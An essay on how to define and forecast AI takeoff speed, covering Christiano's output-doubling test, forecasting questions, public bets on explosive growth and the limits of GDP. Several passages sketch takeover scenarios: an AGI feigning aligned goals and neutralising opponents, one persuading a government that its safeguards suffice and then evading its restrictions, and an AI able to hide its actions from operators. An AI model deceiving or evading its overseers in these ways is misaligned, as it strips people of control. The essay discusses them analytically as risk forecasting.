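A slow takeoff in this sense would still be very fast. Output would double in four years, growing by an average of 18.9% a year, about six times the present rate, and might then double again in one year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. The takeoff is slow only compared with the alternative, in which growth jumps almost directly from roughly its present rate to 100% a year.

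Christiano expected a slow takeoff for two reasons. He thought a weaker AI would arrive before a very powerful one, because "it's easier to build a crappier version of something", and that the weaker AI would have almost as large an effect. He expected someone to have AI that can raise annual growth to perhaps 50% before anyone has AI that can double output in a year, and he thought the gap between the two would probably be years rather than months or decades. He believed this reasoning had a great record with past technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

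The dispute matters because it is about what the world will be like when very powerful AI first arrives. Christiano expects weaker systems to have transformed the economy by then, so that everyone knows something enormous is happening. If he is wrong, the world will look much like it did in 2018, except that somebody will be about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Christiano thought the best argument against him was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, pressed this argument in a long exchange of messages and comments (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building technology, whereas AI companies will try to make every version of their product useful. Yudkowsky answered that some small change to the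 chimpanzee design must still have made a great many abilities possible at once. AI researchers might find a similar change before weaker systems get past regulators and spread through the economy.

Christiano has been partly right. Chatbots and coding agents that fall well short of AGI are useful enough to sell, which an AI equivalent of a chimpanzee presumably would not be. But the test requires world output to double in four years, and a product can sell well without having anywhere near that large an effect.

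Yudkowsky's prediction is hard to express in terms of economic growth. He expected output to grow by about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone within seconds. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, if the AI's later consumption of the solar system counted as the one-year doubling. Christiano was less certain of his view than Yudkowsky was, and according to Astral Codex Ten he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

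### Two invented paths

Suppose that world output starts at 100 and follows one of two paths.

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 9% | 118 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 16% | 137 | 10% | 121 |
| 5 | 28% | 175 | 100% | 243 |
| 6 | 50% | 263 | | |
| 7 | 100% | 525 | | |

On path A, growth passes 15% in year 4 and 30% in year 6. Output doubles over four years if the growth factors for those years multiply to at least 2. Years 2 to 5 give 1.05 × 1.09 × 1.16 × 1.28 = 1.70, and years 3 to 6 give 1.09 × 1.16 × 1.28 × 1.50 = 2.43, so the first four-year doubling is complete in year 6. The first one-year doubling comes in year 7, so path A is a slow takeoff.

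On path B, output has risen by only 21% by the end of year 4, then doubles in year 5, so annual growth passes 15%, 30% and 100% in the same year. Path B counts as fast because the four-year doubling, over years 2 to 5, finishes at the same time as the one-year doubling instead of before it.

On path A, growth rises from 5% to 100% in five years, which would not feel slow to anyone living through it. People would get some warning, though, because they would see 16% growth three years before output doubles in a single year. On path B, the only warning is one year of 10% growth.

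Path B doesn't need a sudden leap in AI. A forum post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows quickly, it has no visible effect on the total until it is almost as large as the rest. GDP can then accelerate very suddenly even if technological progress is gradual.

A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out how quickly the AI part would have to grow. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Hold human output at 100 and let AI output triple every year, from 1.2 to 3.7, 11, 33, 100 and then 300. Total output is then 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. It doubles in the last year. In the four years before that, it rises from 101 to 200, which is just short of doubling. A little ordinary growth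 in human output would complete that doubling, so the takeoff only barely counts as slow.

If AI output grows tenfold every year instead, it might go from 1.25 to 12.5 and then to 125. Total output then goes from about 101 to 112.5 to 225, so the one-year doubling starts when AI has added only an eighth to the economy. That counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at the same rate every year. In this simple model, the result of Christiano's test depends only on whether AI output grows by more or less than about threefold a year. A fast result is therefore not evidence of a discontinuity in AI progress.

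### What history allows

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies a general version of the test to estimates of world output since before the invention of farming. For each doubling of output, over some number of years *n*, it checks whether output had already doubled in 4*n* years or fewer before that doubling began. Setting *n* to 1 gives Christiano's test.

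They found one clear exception and one probable one. Output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, although it had probably never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. The second case is based on a rough extrapolation that output would have taken about 45,000 years to double at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC.

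A third case came close. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The case passes on a technicality, because output had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year stretch. This pattern arose because output fell between 1100 and 1300, and part of the later growth was presumably recovery.

The Industrial Revolution easily meets this test. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output had taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. The doubling time never shrank by more than a factor of three from one doubling to the next.

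This record only weakly supports expecting a slow takeoff. The ancient figures are guesses, mostly from a single dataset by the economist Bradford DeLong, and AI Impacts added a note in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong. The probable exception also coincides with the start of agriculture, one of the two economic changes people most often compare to AI.

The rule also allows much faster acceleration than it appears to. According to the figures in Christiano's list, world output doubled in the 15 years between 1960 and 1975. A doubling in 3.75 years would therefore fit the historical pattern, and the next doubling could then take 0.94 years. Growth could rise from 3% a year to more than 100% within five years and still have a precedent under the rule.

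### Thirty per cent, or ten times

A fixed growth rate is simpler to check than a sequence of doublings. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson used "explosive growth" to mean growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up, but Davidson took 30% seriously because world growth has sped up over a much longer period. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and then a few hundred to reach 3%. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%.

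Davidson didn't treat this as a forecast in itself. He noted that the recent figures, which are better, point to steady growth, while the long record points to acceleration. He gave more weight to the recent figures for the near future and increasing weight to the long record for longer periods.

Cotra used the same factor of ten to define transformative AI. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described it as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. More precisely, it had to make the economy grow ten times faster, which would cut the doubling time from about 25 years to about two and a half.

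Davidson set the threshold at 20% to 30% a year. The lower figure is ten times the 2% growth rate of the richest economies, and the higher is ten times the world's 3%. Which figure is used can change the date of a takeoff. In year 5 of path A, for example, growth is 28%, which meets the lower figure but not the higher one.

Cotra sometimes assumed that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. The threshold then measures how much AI could speed up growth, so AI could be transformative in a year when the published growth figure was still 3%. An economic takeoff has to be defined without this assumption, so that the threshold measures what has actually happened to the economy.

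A growth rate can also mislead when the economy is recovering from a disaster. Suppose a war cuts world output from 100 to 75, and the next year it returns to 100. Output grows 33% in that second year but is no higher than before the war. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, avoid this problem by defining explosive growth as annual world output above 130% of its previous maximum. The recovery in this example doesn't qualify because output only returns to 100% of that maximum.

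Their definition requires only a single year of explosive growth. They chose it knowing that one route to such growth might be temporary, since automating a large share of work quickly could produce a sharp but short-lived rise in growth. If a one-off gain doubled output over two years, the economy would grow by about 41% in each year. Both years would count as explosive growth, even if growth then fell back to 3%.

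Besiroglu defined explosive growth much more strictly in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy. Growth had to be at least ten times the past century's average rate and last at least a decade. Besiroglu gave this a 65% chance once AI automates the vast majority of the tasks people do now, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%. Requiring a decade rules out most one-off gains, so this definition is closer to what people mean by a lasting change in growth. But nobody could confirm the takeoff until ten years after it began, when output would be nearly 14 times as large.

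### Questions that forecasters can score

Christiano's test was precise enough to use as a forecasting question, and it appeared on Metaculus within five weeks of his essay. In April 2025, 221 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) gave a 57% chance that the four-year doubling would come first, with a range of 40% to 65%. The figure was still 57% in October 2025, with 222 forecasters.

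In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, Kiely (2020) asked the simpler question of whether any such doubling will happen before 2050. In October 2025, 92 forecasters gave this a 43% probability. In December 2024, the Metaculus figure for the same question was 34%, from 91 forecasters.

The 57% and 43% figures seem inconsistent, because a slow takeoff by 2050 requires a four-year doubling by 2050 and so cannot be more likely than the doubling itself. Perhaps many forecasters read Christiano's question as conditional, and mean that a takeoff will probably be slow if one happens. They may also be allowing for takeoffs after 2050, or the larger group may be more optimistic about growth.

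The eight-year version, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), stood at 61% in September 2025, with 45 forecasters. Small differences in wording can change the answer. On path A, the eight-year doubling finishes in year 6 and the two-year doubling in year 7, so the path passes on the Metaculus wording. AI Impacts required the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one *begins*, and on path A the two-year doubling begins at the start of year 6. If growth had been 3% in every year before the path started, output would have risen only 1.91-fold in the eight years up to that point. Path A therefore narrowly fails the stricter rule, but it passes the four-year test on either wording.

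Another Metaculus question uses the same threshold as Erdil and Besiroglu. In autumn 2025, 114 forecasters on *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) gave a median date of January 2055, with a range from December 2035 to 2123. *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence* reported an older median of 2127, with a one-in-three chance that world GDP would not cross the threshold before 2199. The shift of more than seventy years reflects how little forecasters have to base these dates on as much as it reflects the evidence for AI.

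Some forecasting questions measure time from an AI milestone instead of a calendar date, which helps separate doubts about when AI will reach human level from doubts about its effect on the economy. In October 2025, 174 forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance of at least 30% growth in one of the fifteen years after human-level AI. In July 2026, 69 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* expected world output to first reach 25% above its previous annual high 3.35 years after AGI.

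A third group expected much slower growth. In 2026, 35 forecasters on Metaculus put world growth five years after AGI at 7.41% a year, with a range of 3.38% to 11.6%. In October 2024, 25 forecasters had put it at 9.27% on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual*. At 7.41%, output takes almost ten years to double. Even at 11.6% it takes more than six, so a world growing steadily at that rate would never meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

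All three could be right if, for example, output grew by 25% in the fourth year after AGI and by 7% in the fifth. But I doubt many forecasters have that path in mind.

 More probably the answers differ because the groups are small, contain different people, and have different AI milestones in mind.

### The Moll–MacAskill bet

People who make a bet have to agree on a data source, a deadline and a way of handling awkward cases. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) sets out the terms of a bet that five people agreed on the social network X on 15 and 16 August 2026. Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll bet against explosive growth, while Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill bet on it.

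The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to one year before the quarter in question. If output per person has been rising steadily, that peak is the figure from a year earlier, so it has to grow by 15% in a single year, and slower growth that adds up to 15% over several years is not enough.

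Moll and Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from MacAskill's side, or four dollars to one. Someone who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even if the chance of winning is 20%, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. Taken at face value, the bet shows that MacAskill's side puts the chance of such growth above 20% and Moll's side puts it below, but not how far above or below.

*Recession rebounds.* Moll proposed measuring growth from the peak so that recovery from a slump would not count. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 80 in a crash and is back at 95 a year later. It has grown by almost 19%, but it is still below its old peak and would have to reach 115 to meet the bet's threshold.

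*Only humans count as population.* MacAskill proposed this clause. Without it, output per "person" could fall during a boom if official statistics ever included AI systems in the population. For example, if output rose by 50% while statisticians added as many AI systems to the population as there are humans, official output per head would drop by a quarter. Under the bet's definition, which counts only humans, it would rise by 50%.

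Both sides agreed to use the official quarterly series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The bet ends as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, so it could be over by 2030. If none has appeared when the BEA first publishes its figure for the last quarter of 2033, Moll's side wins. If a quarter's figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the BEA's third estimate of that quarter. Later revisions won't reopen the bet. A neutral arbiter will settle the bet if the BEA abandons the series or the parties disagree about the result.

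The total combines three separate bets between pairs of people, with the amounts linked to consumer prices. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay his $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has set money aside, so each side is trusting the other to pay.

These terms don't require AI to cause the growth, though it is hard to think of anything else that could produce 15% by 2033. A single qualifying quarter settles the bet, even if growth then returns to 2%.

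The growth MacAskill needs to win would also fall short of the other thresholds. Four years of 15% growth would raise output by 75%, which is less than a doubling. And the United States produces only about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so 15% growth there would add less than four percentage points to world growth, which could leave world output far from doubling in four years.

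In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok called this a genuine and important disagreement. He sided with Moll, who doubts that even very capable AI would change the economy so quickly.

### Barnett's bets, and a bet on the level of output

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, made two similar bets in 2023. *Explosive Growth Bet* (Caplan, 2023) gives the terms of both. Barnett bet Ted Sanders that either world output or world energy consumption would exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak by 1 January 2043. He then bet the economist Bryan Caplan on output alone. Both bets had odds of four to one, the same as the 2026 bet.

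Barnett argued that companies can build computers faster than people can raise children, and can copy software very cheaply. A workforce of AI systems could therefore grow very quickly while also inventing better AI. Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones, stand in the way of any technology. He asked how output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to get building permits. Barnett only needs output to rise by 30%, but even that is very demanding when construction needs planning approval.

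The energy clause gives Barnett a second way to win his bet with Sanders, which could matter if AI systems were running factories and data centres on an enormous scale and official output figures missed much of it. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), researchers also chose unprecedented rises in world energy consumption as a sign of extremely rapid growth. They wanted a few robust, broad indicators because they were very unsure how AI would change society.

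The clause may add little in practice. Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of January 2055 for output 30% above its previous peak. At the time, the median from 40 forecasters for the same rise in energy consumption was August 2073. If they are right, energy will usually be the later signal. An economy can grow by producing more valuable things without a proportional rise in energy use, and power stations take time to build.

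The 2023 and 2026 bets have the same odds but reflect different views. Barnett needs world growth twice as high as MacAskill's side needs in one rich country, but he has almost twenty years rather than about seven. Someone who expects AGI soon but thinks poorer countries will adopt it slowly might take MacAskill's side of one bet and Caplan's side of the other.

What the bettors stake also affects how to interpret the odds. Caplan and Barnett staked shares in an S&P 500 index, worth $2,000 and $500 at the time, because $2,000 in cash would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. The 2026 bet protects the winner against inflation but not against this problem. Extra money matters less to people once they are much richer, so a winner on the fast-growth side would collect when it mattered least to him. Someone betting on fast growth for personal gain should therefore want better odds than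 his true probability implies, and the 20% is only a rough guide to what either side believes.

Caplan has also bet on the level of output rather than its growth rate. He gives the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky bet on both extremes because he suspected that AI would change the economy dramatically but was undecided whether the change would be good or bad.

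A fourfold rise over twenty years needs average growth of only 7.2% a year. That is faster than in the best year of the past six decades, but growth might never reach 15%, let alone 30%. Karnofsky could therefore win even if growth never met any of the other tests for a takeoff. He could also lose if a short burst of explosive growth doubled output and then stopped.

Caplan and Karnofsky agreed to judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan will try to count production that the official figures leave out, such as machines that AI systems build in space and no human ever buys. He also judges the bet, so Karnofsky has to trust him to admit it if Caplan has lost. Moll and MacAskill chose an official series, which leaves much less to argue about, but a boom that American statisticians failed to record would not count.

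## Could AI take off before GDP shows it?

Almost all of these thresholds and bets rely on economic growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, called growth an overrated measure for anyone worried mainly about the danger from AI. He thought the events that decide whether AI goes badly could be over before growth speeds up.

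### The point of no return

Kokotajlo most wants to predict the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He calls it a day for convenience but expects the loss to be gradual, and it could come years before any AI system governs anything. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* gives three examples. A company might have a superhuman AI safely contained, but not know how to give it the right goals and have no time to persuade its rivals not to release their own. Much weaker systems might make so much money that politicians refuse to slow them down, while safety research falls further behind. Or AI persuasion tools might make politics so tribal that no government will listen to warnings.

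The argument that AI could bring about a point of no return before growth accelerates depends on two delays. One set of AI abilities raises world output, but only after firms have had time to put them to use. Another set brings about the point of no return, after a delay of its own. GDP is a good guide to the danger only if the two sets of abilities arrive at about the same time and the delays are about equally long.

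For example, AI that can transform offices and factories might arrive in 2030 and take six years to affect the growth figures. AI that can outmanoeuvre its opponents might arrive in 2033 and take only one year to bring about the point of no return. That point would then come in 2034 and faster growth in 2036, even though the economically useful AI came first. Kokotajlo defines faster growth as about 9% a year or more.

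He gives several reasons why the second delay might be shorter. AI has to be cheaper than people to replace them across the economy, but a single system that secretly directed a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day. Taking power can also be faster than designing products and building factories, which takes companies years. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Instead of conquering anyone, an AI might only have to help convince the people in power that its safeguards work, which many respected people would already be telling them. Growth could also stay low because rival superpowers keep their best AI to themselves.

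One objection is that AI has far more ways to be useful than to seize power, so the economic effects should come first. Kokotajlo replies that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, before growth accelerated, and by then it might also have automated the tasks that make a takeover possible. His reply shows that this order of events is possible, but not that it is likely. AI that automated 5% of tasks would also be an enormous industry, so investors would probably notice it even if the growth rate did not change. Kokotajlo accepts much of this, and thinks the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better measure than GDP.

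### Two scenarios in which the growth test misleads

Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which Christiano's test, whether output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, gives the wrong impression.

In one scenario, AI systems weaker than AGI are already very profitable, and small accidents have frightened everyone. Many organisations have powerful systems of different kinds. But new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output, so growth is still 3%. Then someone builds an AGI that only pretends to share its designers' goals, and it neutralises its opponents long before the earlier inventions have spread. AI research accelerates out of control soon afterwards, and growth goes from 3% to 300% without passing through 30%. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is fast, although people had years of warning.

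In the other scenario, a government partners with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centres. They scale up existing designs and produce a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. A working year of 2,000 hours would cost $20 million, so the AGI replaces few workers. It is bad at handling objects but very good at science and at predicting what people will do, and it persuades the government that its safeguards are sufficient. The point of no return passes quickly. The AGI then spends years acquiring more computing power and getting round its restrictions, and output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. This takeoff counts as slow under the test, although hardly anyone had time to react.

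Each story depends on several specific conditions, and neither shows how often the test would mislead. Kokotajlo expects more warning if takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense, but he doesn't think the link is reliable.

### Did Europe conquer the world before it grew?

Kokotajlo uses European expansion as a historical example. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and forts dominated the world's oceans. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760, and he puts the real surge in world growth at around 1850. In his view, most of the world had passed its point of no return by 1700, while output still seemed to be following the same path as it had since antiquity.

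A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputed the dates, using population as a rough guide to output. That is reasonable for centuries in which extra production mostly fed extra people.

| Population growth per year | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

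On these figures, growth was already accelerating during the conquests. The world's population grew twice as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the five centuries before, and Britain's grew almost three times as fast. But in Spain, which conquered Mexico, growth hardly changed until after 1700.

Kokotajlo replied with estimates of world output, which can support either side. Output grew by about 0.27% a year between 1500 and 1700, the same as in the fifteenth century, so comparing those two periods shows no acceleration. But growth after 1500 was faster than the average from 1000 to 1500, which was only about 0.10% and includes both the disasters of the fourteenth century and the recovery from them.

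The commenter translated the example into modern terms. The American economy would double in 15 years, then again in seven, and only then would a cautious observer agree that something fundamental had changed. Those doublings require growth of 4.7% and then 10.4% a year. The second rate is above Kokotajlo's own 9% threshold, so GDP would have given a few years' warning to people who trusted the figures.

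Kokotajlo conceded that the example was weaker support than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return. It still supports a smaller claim, that the conquerors had won before anyone could be sure that growth had changed. Even this claim depends on doubtful numbers. Asterisk's *GDP: We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* argues that the familiar graph of growth since antiquity doesn't make sense.

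### Ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky goes further than Kokotajlo. He gave Christiano two main reasons for expecting ordinary growth until AI killed everyone.

The first argument is that governments hold the economy back more than a shortage of ideas does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. In an example Yudkowsky imagined, a company has technology that can drive a car perfectly, but the world ends a few years before the car would have been approved. On this view, AI has a large effect on growth only once it is powerful enough to get around governments, and by then it is powerful enough to kill everyone. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, makes the milder part of this argument. If regulators keep AI out of housing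 and medicine, people could have very powerful AI tools without getting much richer, and they would still need a name for that situation.

His second reason is that small changes in a system can have enormous effects. A nuclear reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 more on average, but keeps growing if each causes 1.001. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because its operators would catch it, but an AI that can hide everything has no such reason. An AI's behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its abilities improved smoothly.

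Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and much else, and that some countries would surely allow it. He also thought a slower version of any fatal system would have come first, so that if one AI could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing on a test. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky accepted that such growth, if it clearly came from AI, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Growth figures that would support Yudkowsky are much harder to think of, because he expects ordinary growth right up to the catastrophe, and people who think AI will never amount to much expect ordinary growth too. A few more years of 3% growth would count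 somewhat against Christiano, but wouldn't show which of the other two views was right.

### A small sector that doubles every year

GDP can also give late warning because the AI sector starts out tiny, even without deception, secrecy or regulation. A commenter under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* imagined AI output of $9 billion a year that doubles annually until it is as large as the rest of the world economy. The table rounds the starting figure up to $10 billion and holds the rest of the economy at $100 trillion, so all of the growth comes from AI.

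| Year | AI output ($ trillion) | World output ($ trillion) | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100.01 | – |
| 7 | 1.28 | 101.28 | 0.6% |
| 9 | 5.12 | 105.12 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 10.24 | 110.24 | 4.9% |
| 11 | 20.48 | 120.48 | 9.3% |
| 12 | 40.96 | 140.96 | 17.0% |
| 13 | 81.92 | 181.92 | 29.1% |
| 14 | 163.84 | 263.84 | 45.0% |

The AI sector grows 128-fold in the first seven years, yet it adds less than one percentage point to world growth in each of them. World growth then rises from 2.5% to 29% in four years. Someone who followed only GDP might conclude that a breakthrough happened around year 10, even though AI had grown by exactly 100% every year.

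This still counts as a slow takeoff on Christiano's test. World output more than doubles over years 11 to 14, but it never doubles in a single year, because AI output doubles each year while the rest doesn't grow. The size of the AI industry gives an earlier signal. By year 9, AI accounts for about 5% of world output, which would be hard to miss.

A reply evidently written by Christiano makes much the same point. If AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms the world, he thinks the takeoff will very probably be slow on his definition. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer depends on how one values speculative investment in AI. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but almost all the increase came from scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10% to the kind of leap that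 others had compared to teleportation.

Christiano also noted that the result could depend on how output is measured. If most AI systems end up working on AI research, their output is an investment in better AI, and its value depends on guesses about what that AI will be worth. He thought the takeoff would probably be fast by some measures of output, and plausibly slow by others.

### What GDP leaves out

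GDP adds up goods and services at the prices people pay for them. If a free chatbot gives someone advice that she would have paid $50 for, that $50 isn't counted in GDP. Economists call the difference between what people would pay and what they do pay *consumer surplus*, and it is hard to measure. A commenter under *What do GDP growth curves really mean* mentions a well-known paper that estimated the surplus from one new product, the minivan, but nobody could do that for every product every year.

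Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators based on Nordhaus's tests, has the same problem. One indicator is productivity growth that the standard accounts miss, which by definition no standard source reports. The lab plans to use estimates from its GDP-B project instead.

The value that GDP misses may not be very large, at least for older technology. According to a reply under *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, when economists estimated how much people would pay for free email and social media, the amounts were too small to make a huge difference to growth. Statisticians also missed part of the value of inventions in the 1700s and 1800s, so correcting for missing value might not make recent growth look any faster relative to growth in those centuries. But an AI that can do the work of a doctor or lawyer could be worth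 far more to people than email.

A deeper difficulty comes from the price indexes that statisticians use to combine quantities as different as computers and haircuts. If they valued everything at 1960 prices, modern computing would be worth an absurd amount, because computing power was so expensive then. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) therefore switched in 1996 to *chaining*, which uses each year's prices to work out growth from that year to the next and then links the results together. Growth in any year is roughly a weighted average:

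growth in real GDP ≈ sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If people spend 2% of their money on computing and the amount they buy doubles, computing adds about two percentage points to growth. If the price then falls until computing is only 0.2% of spending, the next doubling adds 0.2 points.

John Wentworth used this to argue, in the LessWrong essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, that measured growth could look smooth even after a massive jump in AI. Goods that become vastly cheaper lose almost all their weight in GDP, so over long periods GDP growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has not transformed.

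Large differences in how much AI cuts costs can have little effect on measured output, as an extreme example shows. A household spends $50 on goods that AI can make and $50 on everything else, and always buys the two in the same proportions. If AI makes its half of the basket 10 times cheaper, the whole basket costs $55, and the household's $100 buys 1.82 times as much as before. If AI makes its half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs $50.005, and the $100 buys almost twice as much as before. The cost reduction is a thousand times greater in the second case, but measured output is only 10% higher than in the first.

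This result assumes that people want more of the cheap goods only if they also get more of everything else. If they instead kept spending half their income on the cheap goods, a chained index would rise about 3.2-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second. AI can therefore raise GDP enormously only if people keep finding uses for the goods it makes cheap.

How a new product reaches the market also affects how much it shows up in GDP. A comment under *What do GDP growth curves really mean* imagines a pill that gives people thirty more years of healthy life. If the pill starts out extremely expensive and gradually becomes cheaper, GDP rises a lot as more people buy it. But a pill that is almost free from the first day adds very little to GDP directly and puts much of the healthcare industry out of work, so the economy might even appear to shrink. The commenter concludes that GDP growth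 tracks progress only when people adopt technology gradually, so a slow takeoff is in a way built into the measure.

New goods can make GDP growth misleading even if they aren't free. The economist Phil Trammell, interviewed in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, says that "real GDP is not a quantity". Suppose people come to spend 99% of their income on a new good whose output isn't growing, and 1% on all the old goods, whose output doubles every year. GDP grows by only about 1% a year, even though the growth in old goods would have counted as explosive in the past.

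### Where the defence of GDP succeeds

GDP has several advantages as a measure of takeoff. Governments publish it for almost every country. Statisticians build it from so many separate records that no AI company could fake a boom, whereas a company can tune its models to a benchmark. Growth also can't reach 15% or 30% unless a great many people are using the technology, so an impressive demonstration isn't enough. Christiano treated output as an indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages, rather than as the thing that matters most.

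In a review of his essay a year later, Kokotajlo wrote that he had discussed it with Christiano but had not persuaded him. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technology, so companies could use one system across the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo's view did not change significantly either, and he still thought the point of no return would probably come first.

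The complaint about price indexes also has a good answer. A commenter on Wentworth's essay points out that the billionth transistor is less valuable than the first, since early ones guided spacecraft and later ones let people watch videos in higher definition. Another commenter shows that if people always spend fixed shares of their income on each good, growth in real GDP tracks their welfare perfectly, however cheap any one good becomes. If AI makes software almost free but leaves housing as scarce as ever, modest GDP growth fairly describes how much better off most people are.

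But GDP can measure living standards accurately and still show very little about who could now overpower whom, because it weights goods by what people spend on them. Whether a drone costs a tenth or a ten-thousandth of what it used to may hardly matter to a shopper, but the difference could decide a war.

High growth is therefore much stronger evidence for a takeoff than low growth is against one. If world output grew by 20% in a year with no slump before it, and the figures held up, it would be hard to deny that an economic takeoff was under way. Growth of 3% doesn't rule out a capability takeoff, because the AI might be secret, expensive, illegal to use or too new to have had much effect. GDP is useful for confirming that AI has transformed the economy, but not for warning people in time to act.

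### What could replace it?

Kokotajlo proposes that people define a slow takeoff by the conditions that would help them survive it. He asks to what extent five things are true in the period before the first major point at which humanity could lose control:

- *Warning shots*: smaller failures happen first, and people can learn from them.
- *Diversity of systems*: the important AI systems differ from one another, instead of all being adapted from one model.
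- *Risk awareness*: far more people are seriously worried about AI.
- *Many actors*: progress is spread across many projects and not concentrated in a few.
- *Upheaval*: new technology has already made the world strange, with many important things happening quickly.

These conditions are closer than GDP to what a government would want to know, and some are fairly easy to observe. But they don't really measure speed, since a one-year takeoff might meet most of them while a ten-year takeoff inside one secretive laboratory might meet none. Some conditions may also be met without the others, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the takeoff was slow. And nobody can identify the right period to examine until they know when the point of no return was, which may be too late. Kokotajlo admits that the definition is imprecise, but thinks it is more important to measure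 the right thing than to be exact. He later agreed with readers that the list was incomplete. One had suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that no one builds an AI with some transformative ability at a time when most influential people think such an AI is very unlikely within a year.

Ajeya Cotra's *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) proposes measuring how many years' worth of progress physical technology makes in one calendar year, where a year's worth is the average annual progress over the past twenty years.

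For instance, if the energy a kilogram of battery can store has been rising by 5% a year, a 28% rise in one year is about five years of progress, because 1.05^5 is about 1.28. AI Impacts uses the same method for jumps, but here it is applied to the physical world instead of to AI. The method doesn't use prices or spending shares, so a technology doesn't count for less when it becomes cheap.

Cotra's three views of takeoff differ in when this number rises and how far. On the *fast* view, it stays low for some months while AI improves its own software, then shoots up. On the *slow* view, it starts to rise before AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work, and climbs over several years. On the *no-takeoff* view, it rises modestly or not at all.

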